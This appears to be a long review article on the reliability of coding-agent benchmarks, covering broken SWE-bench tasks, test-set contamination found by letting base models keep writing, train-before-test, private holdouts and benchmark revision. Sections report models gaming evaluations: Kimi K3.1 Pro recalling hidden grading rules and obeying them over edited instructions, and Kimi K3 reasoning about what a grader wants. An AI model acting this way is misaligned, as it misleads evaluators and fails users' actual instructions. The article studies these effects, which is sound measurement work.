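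An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first review, agents based on Codex ran the tests and inspected the repositories, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

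Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions cause correct work to fail, while tests with low coverage let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents chose it in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

These numbers imply that some models passed tasks they had no fair way of solving. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. Removing the 200 tasks that the agents' review found broken leaves 531, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Low coverage accounts for about 30 of the broken tasks, which leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with faults that should have made them harder. With the engineers' figures, there are at least 36 such passes. The models may have remembered the fixes, guessed the missing requirements from nearby code, or learned from similar training tasks what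 such tests usually demand. The July audit looked for faulty tasks and doesn't show which explanation is right.

OpenAI attributes the faults to the tasks' origin in pull requests. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check the change they have just made, often after a long discussion that the task description leaves out. They don't design these tests to accept every correct solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. The February audit had also recommended password-protecting published benchmarks and adding canary strings, unusual pieces of text that let developers find a benchmark in their training data and remove it.

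### Base models that recite the test

A base model has only learned to continue text, so researchers usually test one by showing it several solved examples followed by a new question. A base model that has answered the question may keep going and write another question in the same format. Qin and colleagues noticed that some models continued with real questions from the test set, and they turned this into a test for contamination:

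1. They gave the model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, as in an ordinary evaluation.
2. They disabled the signals that normally end an answer, so the model kept writing until it reached a length limit.
3. They compared everything after the answer with the rest of the benchmark, leaving out the examples and the question in the prompt.
4. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options or supporting text, and the reference answer.

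The model's output could differ from the benchmark text only in capitals and spacing. For HumanEval, the model had to write out the benchmark's own solution, and a different program that passed the tests didn't count. A match is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence. Earlier methods often gave a model the first half of a question and asked for the rest, but the first half supplies clues.

Qin and colleagues tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of leaked items in HumanEval, the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and the graduate-level GPQA.

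| Base model | HumanEval | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3 | 80.1 | 85.4 | 34.6 |

After solving HumanEval's Problem 66, the ERNIE model wrote Problems 67 to 70 in order, with their reference solutions. It also copied the misspelling "examble". In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote completely matched the benchmark's. Producing items in test-set order suggests that the training data included a copy of the test file, not just scattered quotations from web pages. It doesn't show whether anyone at Baidu put the file there on purpose.

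The method can also produce false alarms when test items are closely related. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. For each of the four models, between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande appeared to have leaked, even for the two models with few matches elsewhere. Qin and colleagues don't treat those matches as evidence of contamination.

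### Scores without the leaked items

Knowing that a model has seen an item doesn't reveal whether it needed to. Qin and colleagues address this with an Anti-Hack score, which marks every leaked item wrong and leaves the number of items unchanged. If s_i is the model's ordinary score on item i, and ℓ_i is 1 if the item leaked and 0 if it didn't, then

Anti-Hack score = (1/n) Σ s_i (1 − ℓ_i)

for a benchmark of n items. Qin and colleagues averaged the result over all 20 benchmarks.

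| Base model | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |

The ERNIE model drops from first place to last. However, the Anti-Hack score counts every memorised item as a failure, even if the model could have solved it anyway. If 96.3% of a benchmark leaks, the score can't exceed 3.7%, however good the model is. ERNIE got this maximum on HumanEval because it solved all six problems that didn't leak.

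The published figures also make it possible to calculate roughly how well a model did on the leaked items and on the rest.

| Model and benchmark | Score on leaked items | Score on other items |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo, HumanEval | 99% | 98% |
| ERNIE, OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% |
| ERNIE, GSM8K | 92% | 86% |
| ERNIE, GPQA | 76% | 50% |

On the easier benchmarks, the models did almost as well on items they hadn't recited as on those they had. On GPQA, the difference was 26 points. ERNIE's overall GPQA score of 59.2% was well ahead of the other three models' scores (47.5% to 50.9%), but its score on questions it hadn't recited was about the same as theirs. Memorization probably explains much of that lead, unless the leaked questions happen to be easier.

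Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, ERNIE scores about 84% on the items with no match, which would still put it first. That figure is probably too high, because a model that recites 80% of a test set has probably also seen the items for which the search found no match. The Anti-Hack score of 68.55 is too low, so the model's real ability probably lies between the two. The evidence that Baidu's training data contained test items is very strong, but the claim that ERNIE is the weakest of the four models depends on giving it no credit for anything it recited.

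The strict matching rule can also change a score greatly. HumanEval and HumanEval+ contain the same 164 questions but often have different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but because the solutions didn't match, only 6.1% counted as leaked. Its Anti-Hack score is therefore 3.7 on HumanEval and 78.7 on HumanEval+. WinoGrande distorts scores less. Its matches count against every model even though they aren't evidence of contamination, and they account for more than a third of the points lost by both DeepSeek and Hy3.

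Contamination in a base model also affects later experiments that use it. A researcher who trained the ERNIE model with test results as rewards and then measured the gain on HumanEval would have started from a model that had already learned nearly all the answers. Qin and colleagues want developers to publish contamination checks and adjusted scores as standard practice. Ganhotra (2026) similarly argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every coding leaderboard should include audit results, a list of the hidden requirements in its tests, leakage checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The list of hidden requirements would be particularly useful for cases like `edit_only`, which a search for copied test items would miss.

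### Altered tasks and hidden rules

Released agents have had much more training than their base models, and they rarely recite a test set when given a task. Two reports from the autumn of 2026 looked for other signs of exposure to benchmark content, and Qin and colleagues repeated the work in both.

MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames. Lo and Lo found that such changes sharply reduced many agents' scores. In a replication, Qin and colleagues ran two models in the same harness, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

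| Measure | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Score on original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Score on altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The replication confirms the direction of the original finding. Qin and colleagues took the drops as a sign that models may have overfitted to familiar tasks, but an extra requirement can also make a task harder for everyone. Separating the two effects would require running a model that finished training before DeepSWE appeared, or having programmers attempt both versions. If that earlier model also lost 13 points, the drop would reflect difficulty. The two models' drops differ by only about two tasks, which is too few to suggest that one is more overfitted than the other.

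A drop like this also doesn't show whether the cause is contamination or benchmark-targeted training. An agent that had memorised the original solution would fail the altered task by repeating it, but an agent would also fail if it had practised on similar tasks until it applied their usual conventions without reading the instructions closely.

The other report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, comes closer to showing contamination. In its reasoning on 23.3% of its attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a grading rule that appears only in the hidden tests, as if the rule were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of the rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

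Qin and colleagues checked for the same behaviour in two ways. First, they had the model solve each task normally, and an automatic judge looked for hidden rules that were in neither the instructions nor anything the model had read so far. Second, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it would list the instructions it had received.

| Measurement | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
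| Original report, normal solving | 23.3% of attempts | 0% |
| Replication, normal solving | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Replication, listing instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

The replication's lower rate is compatible with the original. Each model made one attempt per task, and with only 63 attempts, a 95% confidence interval around 14.3% runs from about 8% to 25%. The difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance. If both were equally prone to this behaviour, at least nine of the ten cases would come from K3.1 Pro only about 1% of the time.

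One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no limits on the singers' ranges. When K3.1 Pro listed its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges from the hidden tests. Choral ranges are fairly standard, so the model could have filled them in from general knowledge. A second example is harder to explain that way. While calculating radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an additional correction and had a physical reason to include it, but left it out after deciding that its instructions prohibited it. The task contains no such prohibition, and the hidden test accepted the answer.

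Kimi K3 is a useful comparison because it shares a base with K3.1 Pro. Kimi's October 2026 launch post describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training (the stage after general training on text), including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. If the rules came from general knowledge, K3 should have learned most of them too. The later training therefore probably introduced them, although it may also have made K3.1 Pro better at predicting what a test author will check.

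The strongest evidence that the model was not just predicting the rules is that the agent did not follow the edited task, since a model that had only predicted them should follow instructions that contradict its prediction. None of these results shows how the rules got into the training. The model might have been trained on the hidden tests or on examples that contained the rules. Reinforcement learning on the tasks could also teach a rule without showing it to the model, because only rollouts that follow the rule are rewarded. According to the launch post, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Just a few tasks solved with hidden rules would account for much of K3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-6 Astra.

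### Practice distorts comparisons too

Training a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark can make comparisons misleading, even if the training data contains no test items. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) call this training on the test task. A benchmark score depends on both a model's underlying ability and its familiarity with that kind of task. If one developer trains on many similar tasks and another trains on none, the difference between their models' scores partly reflects that difference in training.

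Pan and colleagues' terminal agents show how large this effect can be. Qwen3-32B scored 4.1% before training on synthetic tasks and 31.8% after. If the two versions had come from different companies, a leaderboard reader might conclude that one company had a far more capable model.

The main question is whether such practice adds ability or reveals ability the model already has. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest the second, at least for small functions, because their base model improved sharply on HumanEval+ but not on LiveCodeBench. By contrast, an agent that learns to stop repeating a failed command has gained a skill it can use on many tasks.

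To remove differences in preparation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose train-before-test, in which an evaluator fine-tunes every model on the same task examples before scoring it. A model that has already had plenty of practice gains little from this, while an unprepared one catches up. Wang and Heckel (2026) recount in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that this procedure removed apparent gaps between older and newer models. It also made rankings more consistent across related benchmarks, as one would expect if the scores had come closer to measuring a shared ability.

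The evaluator has to choose the training examples, and this choice can affect the result as much as the models do. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Some benchmarks have no training set, and others have an unsuitable one. For instance, the training set for the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU consists largely of reading-comprehension questions.

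### Reinforcement learning before the test

Wang and Heckel replace the training set with the benchmark's own questions. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning alignment, has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, using GRPO. This teaches it the expected format.
2. The model answers the benchmark's other questions many times, without access to the correct answers. For each question, the most common answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0.

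If five of eight attempts at a problem give 12 and three give 15, the update makes 12 more likely even if the correct answer is 15. The method works as long as the most common answer is usually right. The first stage matters because a model that hasn't learned the format may produce too few sensible answers for a useful vote.

Wang and Heckel applied this two-stage procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions averaged 27 points higher than the base model. After every model had gone through the procedure, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model scored higher than several of the fine-tuned versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on solutions from a much stronger model, kept its lead. Using a different single practice question changed MATH500 scores by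 less than a point.

The method trains models on the test questions, though not on their answers. Because the models might simply adapt to those questions, Wang and Heckel ran the method on half of MATH500 and scored the models on the other half. The two scores were nearly identical, so the models hadn't just adapted to particular questions.

They conclude that many of the reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. This is plausible, but the two stages are themselves reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training that produced several of the fine-tuned models. If this training does improve reasoning, it would also improve the base model and close the gap in the same way. The 27-point figure also uses scores from the models' original papers, so a change in test conditions may explain some of the shrinkage. The result does show that the base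 model was much closer to the fine-tuned versions than the published scores suggested, since it could catch up using only one labelled example.

All of these experiments use questions with short answers, mainly in mathematics. Voting is harder for code because two correct programs rarely have the same text. An evaluator could run the programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs, but a repository or terminal task may have many acceptable final states. Each agent rollout also takes far longer than an answer to a mathematics problem. And the evaluator must be able to train every model, which usually rules out models without released weights. Train-before-test is therefore better suited to comparing open models and training methods than to ranking the leading commercial agents.

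### In defence of practice

A developer could reply that practising a useful task is the purpose of training. Companies want agents that fix reported issues, and training on thousands of issues is a sensible way to build them. If an agent then fixes more new issues, its higher score correctly reflects its ability at that task, whether or not it has improved at anything else. Removing the effect of practice from the scores would hide a real difference from a customer who plans to use the agent as it is. A developer who plans to fine-tune the model further has more reason to compare models after equal practice.

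In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent is given a program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The company Vetto argues in *ProgramBench Vetted* that such tasks are valuable for reinforcement learning because many separate checks provide frequent feedback, while the agent still has to build one coherent program. The four leading agents in the original ProgramBench study spent between 23% and 34% of their actions investigating how the program behaved, a skill that should be useful well beyond this benchmark.

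Vetto also argues that having seen a program's source code in training doesn't necessarily invalidate the task, because the model may be unable to retrieve the code when it starts from the program's behaviour. Vetto compares this to the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". The analogy is imperfect because the documentation may identify the program and let the model recall the code by name. The SWE-bench audit shows that models can sometimes produce the exact fix from a short description, so whether a model can retrieve the code would need testing for each benchmark.

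The defence is weakest where training teaches the habits of a benchmark's graders. LatchBio, a biotechnology software company, read many of the 2,544 rollouts that Kimi K3 produced on its biology benchmarks. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model often spent much of its reasoning on what a "grader" or reference solution might require, even when there was no grader. LatchBio placed the model close to Claude Opus 4.6 on this work, although its coding scores rivalled those of much newer models. The difference may partly be because the model is better at code than at biology. Even so, practice in reading unfamiliar code or checking a result would help with both the benchmark and the job, whereas guessing what a grader wants doesn't help someone who needs a data set analysed.

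## Checking that a gain is not specific to the benchmark

A score can rise after training because the model has improved at programming, because it was trained on tasks in the benchmark's format, because its training data contained test items, or because the developer picked a version that scored well by chance. No single check can distinguish all four causes.

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
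|---|---|---|
| Search for overlap between training and test tasks | Copied or reworded test items | Practice on similar tasks; test items from the model's earlier training |
| Separate development and test tasks | A version that was lucky on the development tasks | Contamination, practice or faulty tests that affect both sets |
| Private test set | Memorised public tasks | Practice on similar tasks |
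| Tasks written after the training data was collected | Memorised older tasks | Practice on similar tasks |
| Altered versions of known tasks | Memorised answers; habits that override the instructions | Skill limited to that family of tasks |
| Another harness | Skill that depends on particular tools or prompts | Memorised tasks |
| Another benchmark | Skill limited to one kind of task | Practice that covers both benchmarks; flaws that their tests share |

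### Searching for copied tasks

The usual overlap search looks for long runs of identical text. *Tmax* (2026), a paper on training terminal agents, flags a training task if any 13 consecutive tokens of its description also appear in a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. The search flagged none of Tmax's own tasks and at most 0.5% of any other training set it covered. It is quick, but changing one word in every 13 is enough to evade it.

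Zou and colleagues also looked for reworded copies. They compared the instructions of their 1,535 terminal training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmarks, or about five million pairs:

1. They converted the text to lower case, split it into words and searched for shared runs of 13 or 14 words. There were none.
2. They scored every pair on shared five-word sequences and on overall vocabulary. A further search, for runs of eight words or mathematical symbols, found 405 pairs with something in common.
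3. For each benchmark, they collected the ten pairs with the most similar vocabulary and the five closest pairs on each of the other two measures.
4. A language model read the resulting 190 pairs in full and judged whether one task was a copy or paraphrase of the other. It found no copies.

The similarity for five-word sequences is the number of different sequences that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. The highest value for any pair was 0.006. At that value, two descriptions with 500 different sequences each would share about six.

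This is good evidence that the training tasks don't include lightly reworded test items. The search might have missed a copy in completely different words, because it selected pairs by their wording before passing them to the language model. It also compared only task descriptions, so it wouldn't find a training task with a new story but the same hidden tests. And it couldn't cover the data used in the Qwen model's earlier training, or the training data of the DeepSeek model that produced the example rollouts.

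### Keeping tasks back

Separate development and test tasks guard against choosing a version that scored well by luck, but comparing only the final scores on the two sets can hide the problem. In the Terminal-Bench search of *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Claude Code's harness ended just 3.3 points lower on the test tasks than on the development tasks. However, the starting harness had scored 11.5 points higher on the test tasks, so most of the development gain had not carried over. The researchers had balanced the two sets by difficulty, but with so few tasks, a starting difference of that size is only about one standard error. Readers therefore need both the starting and final scores on each set.

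The test tasks must also not influence any decision, a condition that the researchers' own system, Arbor, did not meet. Even with a clean split, both sets share a format and a style of test. Taking the final score from a different benchmark, as ParetoRSI-Gym did for code, is a stricter check.

A private test set extends the split to everyone outside the organisation that owns it. *Let It Flow* introduced Terminal Bench Pro, with 200 public and 200 private tasks, alongside the ROME model. These are four of the 13 models it tested:

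| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 40.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 33.0 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.8 | 29.5 | 5.3 |

ROME beats GPT-5 Mini on the public tasks but scores eight points below it on the private ones. All 13 models did worse on the private tasks, which are probably harder and seem to suit some models better than others. ROME's result therefore needn't mean that it was trained on the public tasks, although the same team built ROME and the benchmark. GLM-4.5 Air lost 17 points too, and its developers could hardly have trained on the public tasks, because the model comes from another company and was already available when the benchmark appeared.

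The important measure is therefore how far a model's difference between public and private scores departs from the usual difference. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, public and private results for 47 model configurations had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model stood out. The differences varied more in *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how agents use software tools and has 500 tasks in each half. One model scored 0.8 points lower on the public half than on the private half, and another scored 9.6 points higher. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher on the public half, and Anthropic's averaged 4.8 points higher. The benchmark's developers treat such patterns as a reason to investigate, not as evidence that a model memorised the tasks.

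An evaluator can generate new tasks instead of protecting a fixed set. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) has 41 families of electrical engineering problems and a program that generates new cases from a secret random seed. Three agents did no worse on new cases than on the published ones, so there was no sign of memorised answers. However, their scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference. Generated cases also avoid a weakness of hand-altered tasks such as those in MaxxBench, where an extra requirement can make the task harder.

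Tasks can also be new because someone wrote them after the training data was collected. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 such software tasks in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, its authors wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model can't learn a fix from a project's public history, as it can with SWE-bench. This protection weakens once the tasks are public, and it doesn't rule out gains from practice on tasks of the same kind.

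### Changing the harness

A model may score higher by learning one harness's commands without getting better at the tasks. *Tmax* reports that small models did worse in Terminus 2, the usual harness for Terminal-Bench, than in simpler harnesses, which it attributes to Terminus 2's more complex format for tool calls. Training in Terminus 2 could therefore raise a score only by teaching that format. Testing the trained model in another harness would show whether this had happened.

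When a benchmark has a time limit, training that makes an agent faster can raise its score even if the agent learns to solve nothing new. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the Codex harness than with Terminus 2. When they allowed 32 times as long, most of that gap closed, and for GPT-5.4 mini a 30-point gap shrank to five. The gaps were mostly due to Terminus 2 being slower. At the normal limit, over half of all failed attempts had run out of time.

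### One training run, six benchmarks

In October 2026, Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI combined several of these checks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks written by experts. They used reinforcement learning and went through the tasks about once. The reward gave partial credit for the requested changes and nothing if an existing test broke.

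They took several steps to keep training and testing apart:

- They collected all the training tasks before the release of DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 very long software projects.
- They compared every training task with all six benchmarks and found none that overlapped with a test task or derived from one, though they don't describe how they searched.
- They decided in advance which checkpoint to test and tuned no settings on any benchmark, so the reported scores aren't the best of several.
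- They ran two of the benchmarks in harnesses that the model had not used in training.

| Benchmark | Harness | Before | After | Gain in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (731 tasks) | mini-swe-agent | 60.1 | 64.8 | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE (113) | mini-swe-agent | 31.0 | 43.4 | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | Terminus 2 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
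| Terminal-Bench 3 (74) | mini-swe-agent | 1.4 | 12.1 | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (66) | mini-swe-agent | 0.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon (20) | Claude Code | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

The trained model had one run on each benchmark, and three of the six intervals for the gain include zero. SWE-Marathon has the largest gain in points, but that is a rise from one solved task to five. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the team counted that pair once and pooled five sets. The pooled gain was 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall improvement.

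The Terminal-Bench 2.1 result should be read with some caution because the "before" score comes from another company, Artificial Analysis. A third company measured nearly the same score (67.0%), so the baseline is probably sound for those companies' servers. But Surge may have run the trained model on faster or slower hardware, which could affect its score because the benchmark limits real time. DeepSWE's baseline also came from outside, but Surge's own run of the original model scored lower, at 26.5%, which would make the gain larger. Without these two benchmarks, the pooled result is weaker but still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

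To find out what the model had learned, the team read attempts at tasks that only the trained version solved. The original model had often come close. Among its 83 failed attempts on DeepSWE, the median attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. On one task for the web framework FastAPI, which listed 20 requirements, the original model built nearly everything but wrote two methods as standalone functions instead of attaching them to the object named in the specification. That mistake caused 16 of 137 tests to fail. The trained model attached both methods to the correct object and passed all the tests.

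In another case, a SWE-Marathon task required a program to decompress files but included no working program to check it against. The trained model first wrote a compressor to create test files and check whether its decompressor restored them. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to finish its work, that is, to carry out every requirement, protect existing behaviour and find independent ways to check a result. Its median number of steps on DeepSWE also fell from 150 to 98.

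These habits would be useful in almost any software project, and they could plausibly explain gains on so many benchmarks. But the team focused on tasks where the trained model did better, and because each model attempted each task only once, some of those differences are luck. Examining the tasks that only the original model solved would show whether these habits are more common in the trained model.

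The study also provides limited evidence about work unlike the training tasks, even though it uses six benchmarks. The training tasks have the same formats as SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and five of the six benchmarks consist of similar repository or terminal tasks. SWE-Marathon, the benchmark least like the training data, provides the weakest statistical evidence. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, so part of the gain on that benchmark could come from better guesses about what faulty tests require.

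Surge supplies training data of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in showing that expert-written tasks produce broad gains. The study doesn't include the same training on cheaper, automatically generated tasks, so it is good evidence that this training helped, but not that the experts' involvement caused the improvement.

### When gains don't carry over

JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for public models that other groups had trained for SWE-bench. The team created three new kinds of task from Django, the project behind almost half of SWE-bench Verified: writing a method from its description, finishing a partly written method, and repairing a broken one using the output of a failed test. The team also used 341 LiveCodeBench problems.

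The models had improved greatly on SWE-bench, but on four other tests their scores fell more often than they rose. None improved on all four. Only DeepSWE-Preview, which is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, improved more often than it got worse. When the team trained its own models on one kind of Django task at a time, each model became much better at that kind of task but showed little consistent improvement on the other kinds.

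This is a strong reason not to treat a SWE-bench score as a measure of general programming ability, but it doesn't show that the SWE-bench gains were false. The new tasks allowed only one attempt, whereas agents on SWE-bench explore a repository, run code and revise their work. Training could improve those skills without making the model better at writing a method in one go.

The two studies are compatible if practice on agent tasks carries over mainly to other agent tasks. Zou and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After training on terminal rollouts, their model rose from 20.5% to 31.8% on VitaBench, where agents handle requests across several everyday services, and from 79.0% to 84.5% on the airline section of τ²-bench. But their model learned by imitating a different model, so it may also have picked up that model's general behavior. Running Surge's trained model on the JetBrains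 tasks would test more directly whether the gains carry over mainly to agent tasks.

### Revising a benchmark

All these checks depend on the benchmark staying sound. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to produce version 2.1. In 16 of them, the tests did not match the instructions. One task's tests required the agent to leave every byte of a database file unchanged, but the instructions didn't mention this. Twelve tasks had broken after release because software packages, websites or online services had changed, and eight had problems such as too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one fault.

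Buchanan and colleagues argue that benchmarks need continuous maintenance, like other software, because outside services keep changing and stronger agents find valid solutions that the test authors didn't foresee. In their workflow, one AI agent collects user reports and records of past attempts, a second looks for faults and drafts a repair, and a third challenges the diagnosis and reruns the reference solution. A person then decides whether to accept the change. The workflow found 20 of the 28 tasks that were repaired in the final release and flagged 15 others that weren't, so it is useful for deciding which tasks people should examine but can't replace their judgment.

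Revision makes old and new scores harder to compare. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.958, but individual scores moved by up to 12 points and some agents moved by as many as three places. The line that best fits their results is

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would thus be expected to score about 64.5% on the new one without any improvement. A developer who compared a new model's score on 2.1 with an older model's score on 2.0 would count those 4.5 points as progress. Subtracting 4.5 points from every new score wouldn't fix this, because the repairs affected agents differently. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over seven points more than the line predicts, while the two weakest agents lost points.

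Buchanan and colleagues want each revision of a benchmark to have a number, a fixed identifier for every task and a public record of the changes. Evaluators still have to rerun older models on each new version, which costs money and may be impossible once a company has withdrawn a model. But leaving the tasks alone wouldn't keep scores comparable either. If a website that a task depends on disappears, models tested before and after that are doing different tasks under the same version number.

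Repairing tasks also does not reduce contamination, because the corrected tasks are as public as the old ones. Only new or private tasks help with that.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

A leaderboard usually shows one number per model and leaves out the faults behind it. Ganhotra describes an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, unaware that the model may have memorised some of the tasks. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail. The trail would record audit results, hidden requirements, leakage checks, what reviewers removed, a score for any cleaner subset, and how much uncertainty remains.

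Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its SWE-bench audits without the verdicts on individual tasks. Anyone with those verdicts and a model's result on each task could recalculate the model's score on the sound tasks without running it again. For SWE-Bench Pro, this might show whether Surge's 4.7-point gain came from tasks with fair tests.

The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't publish how it had chosen or checked the tasks, or any scores for other companies' models. An audit trail would make such a score easier to interpret, although outsiders would still have to trust the company's account of tasks they couldn't see.

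### Public or secret tasks

Publishing part of the audit trail could spoil a benchmark. A list of unstated requirements, such as the `edit_only` parameter in one Django task, helps people interpret old scores but also exposes future models to what the tests check for. Publishing the tasks themselves creates the same conflict.

Outsiders can find faults in a benchmark when its tasks and logs are public. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro's public tasks because it could read their instructions and tests. According to NIST, SWE-bench's public logs let users assess afterwards how much a loophole in the projects' version history had affected the leaderboard. If a benchmark is secret, outsiders have to rely on its owner to look for such problems.

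*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes keeping the questions and answers secret while publishing what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The paper compares this to the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner protects the current questions but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. This openness matters most when the owner has a conflict of interest, for instance because it sells services to the companies it ranks.

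Testing a commercial model on a private benchmark usually means sending every question in full to the developer's servers, so even one evaluation can expose the benchmark to the company with the strongest reason to want it. The developer may store the questions, and they may end up in later training data.

Benchmark developers can allow some inspection without publishing everything. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate between people, attaches a hash to each of its test profiles, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text changes. The paper also describes how a third party can audit the private profiles without seeing them. Hashes can help show that nobody has altered the tasks, but not that the tasks were fair to begin with.

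NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks and withholding the rest. Outsiders can then examine real tests and attempts, but their findings apply to the withheld tasks only if the two sets are similar. That similarity is hard to guarantee. Experts wrote and reviewed Terminal Bench Pro's public and private tasks through the same process, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 10.5 points lower on the private ones.
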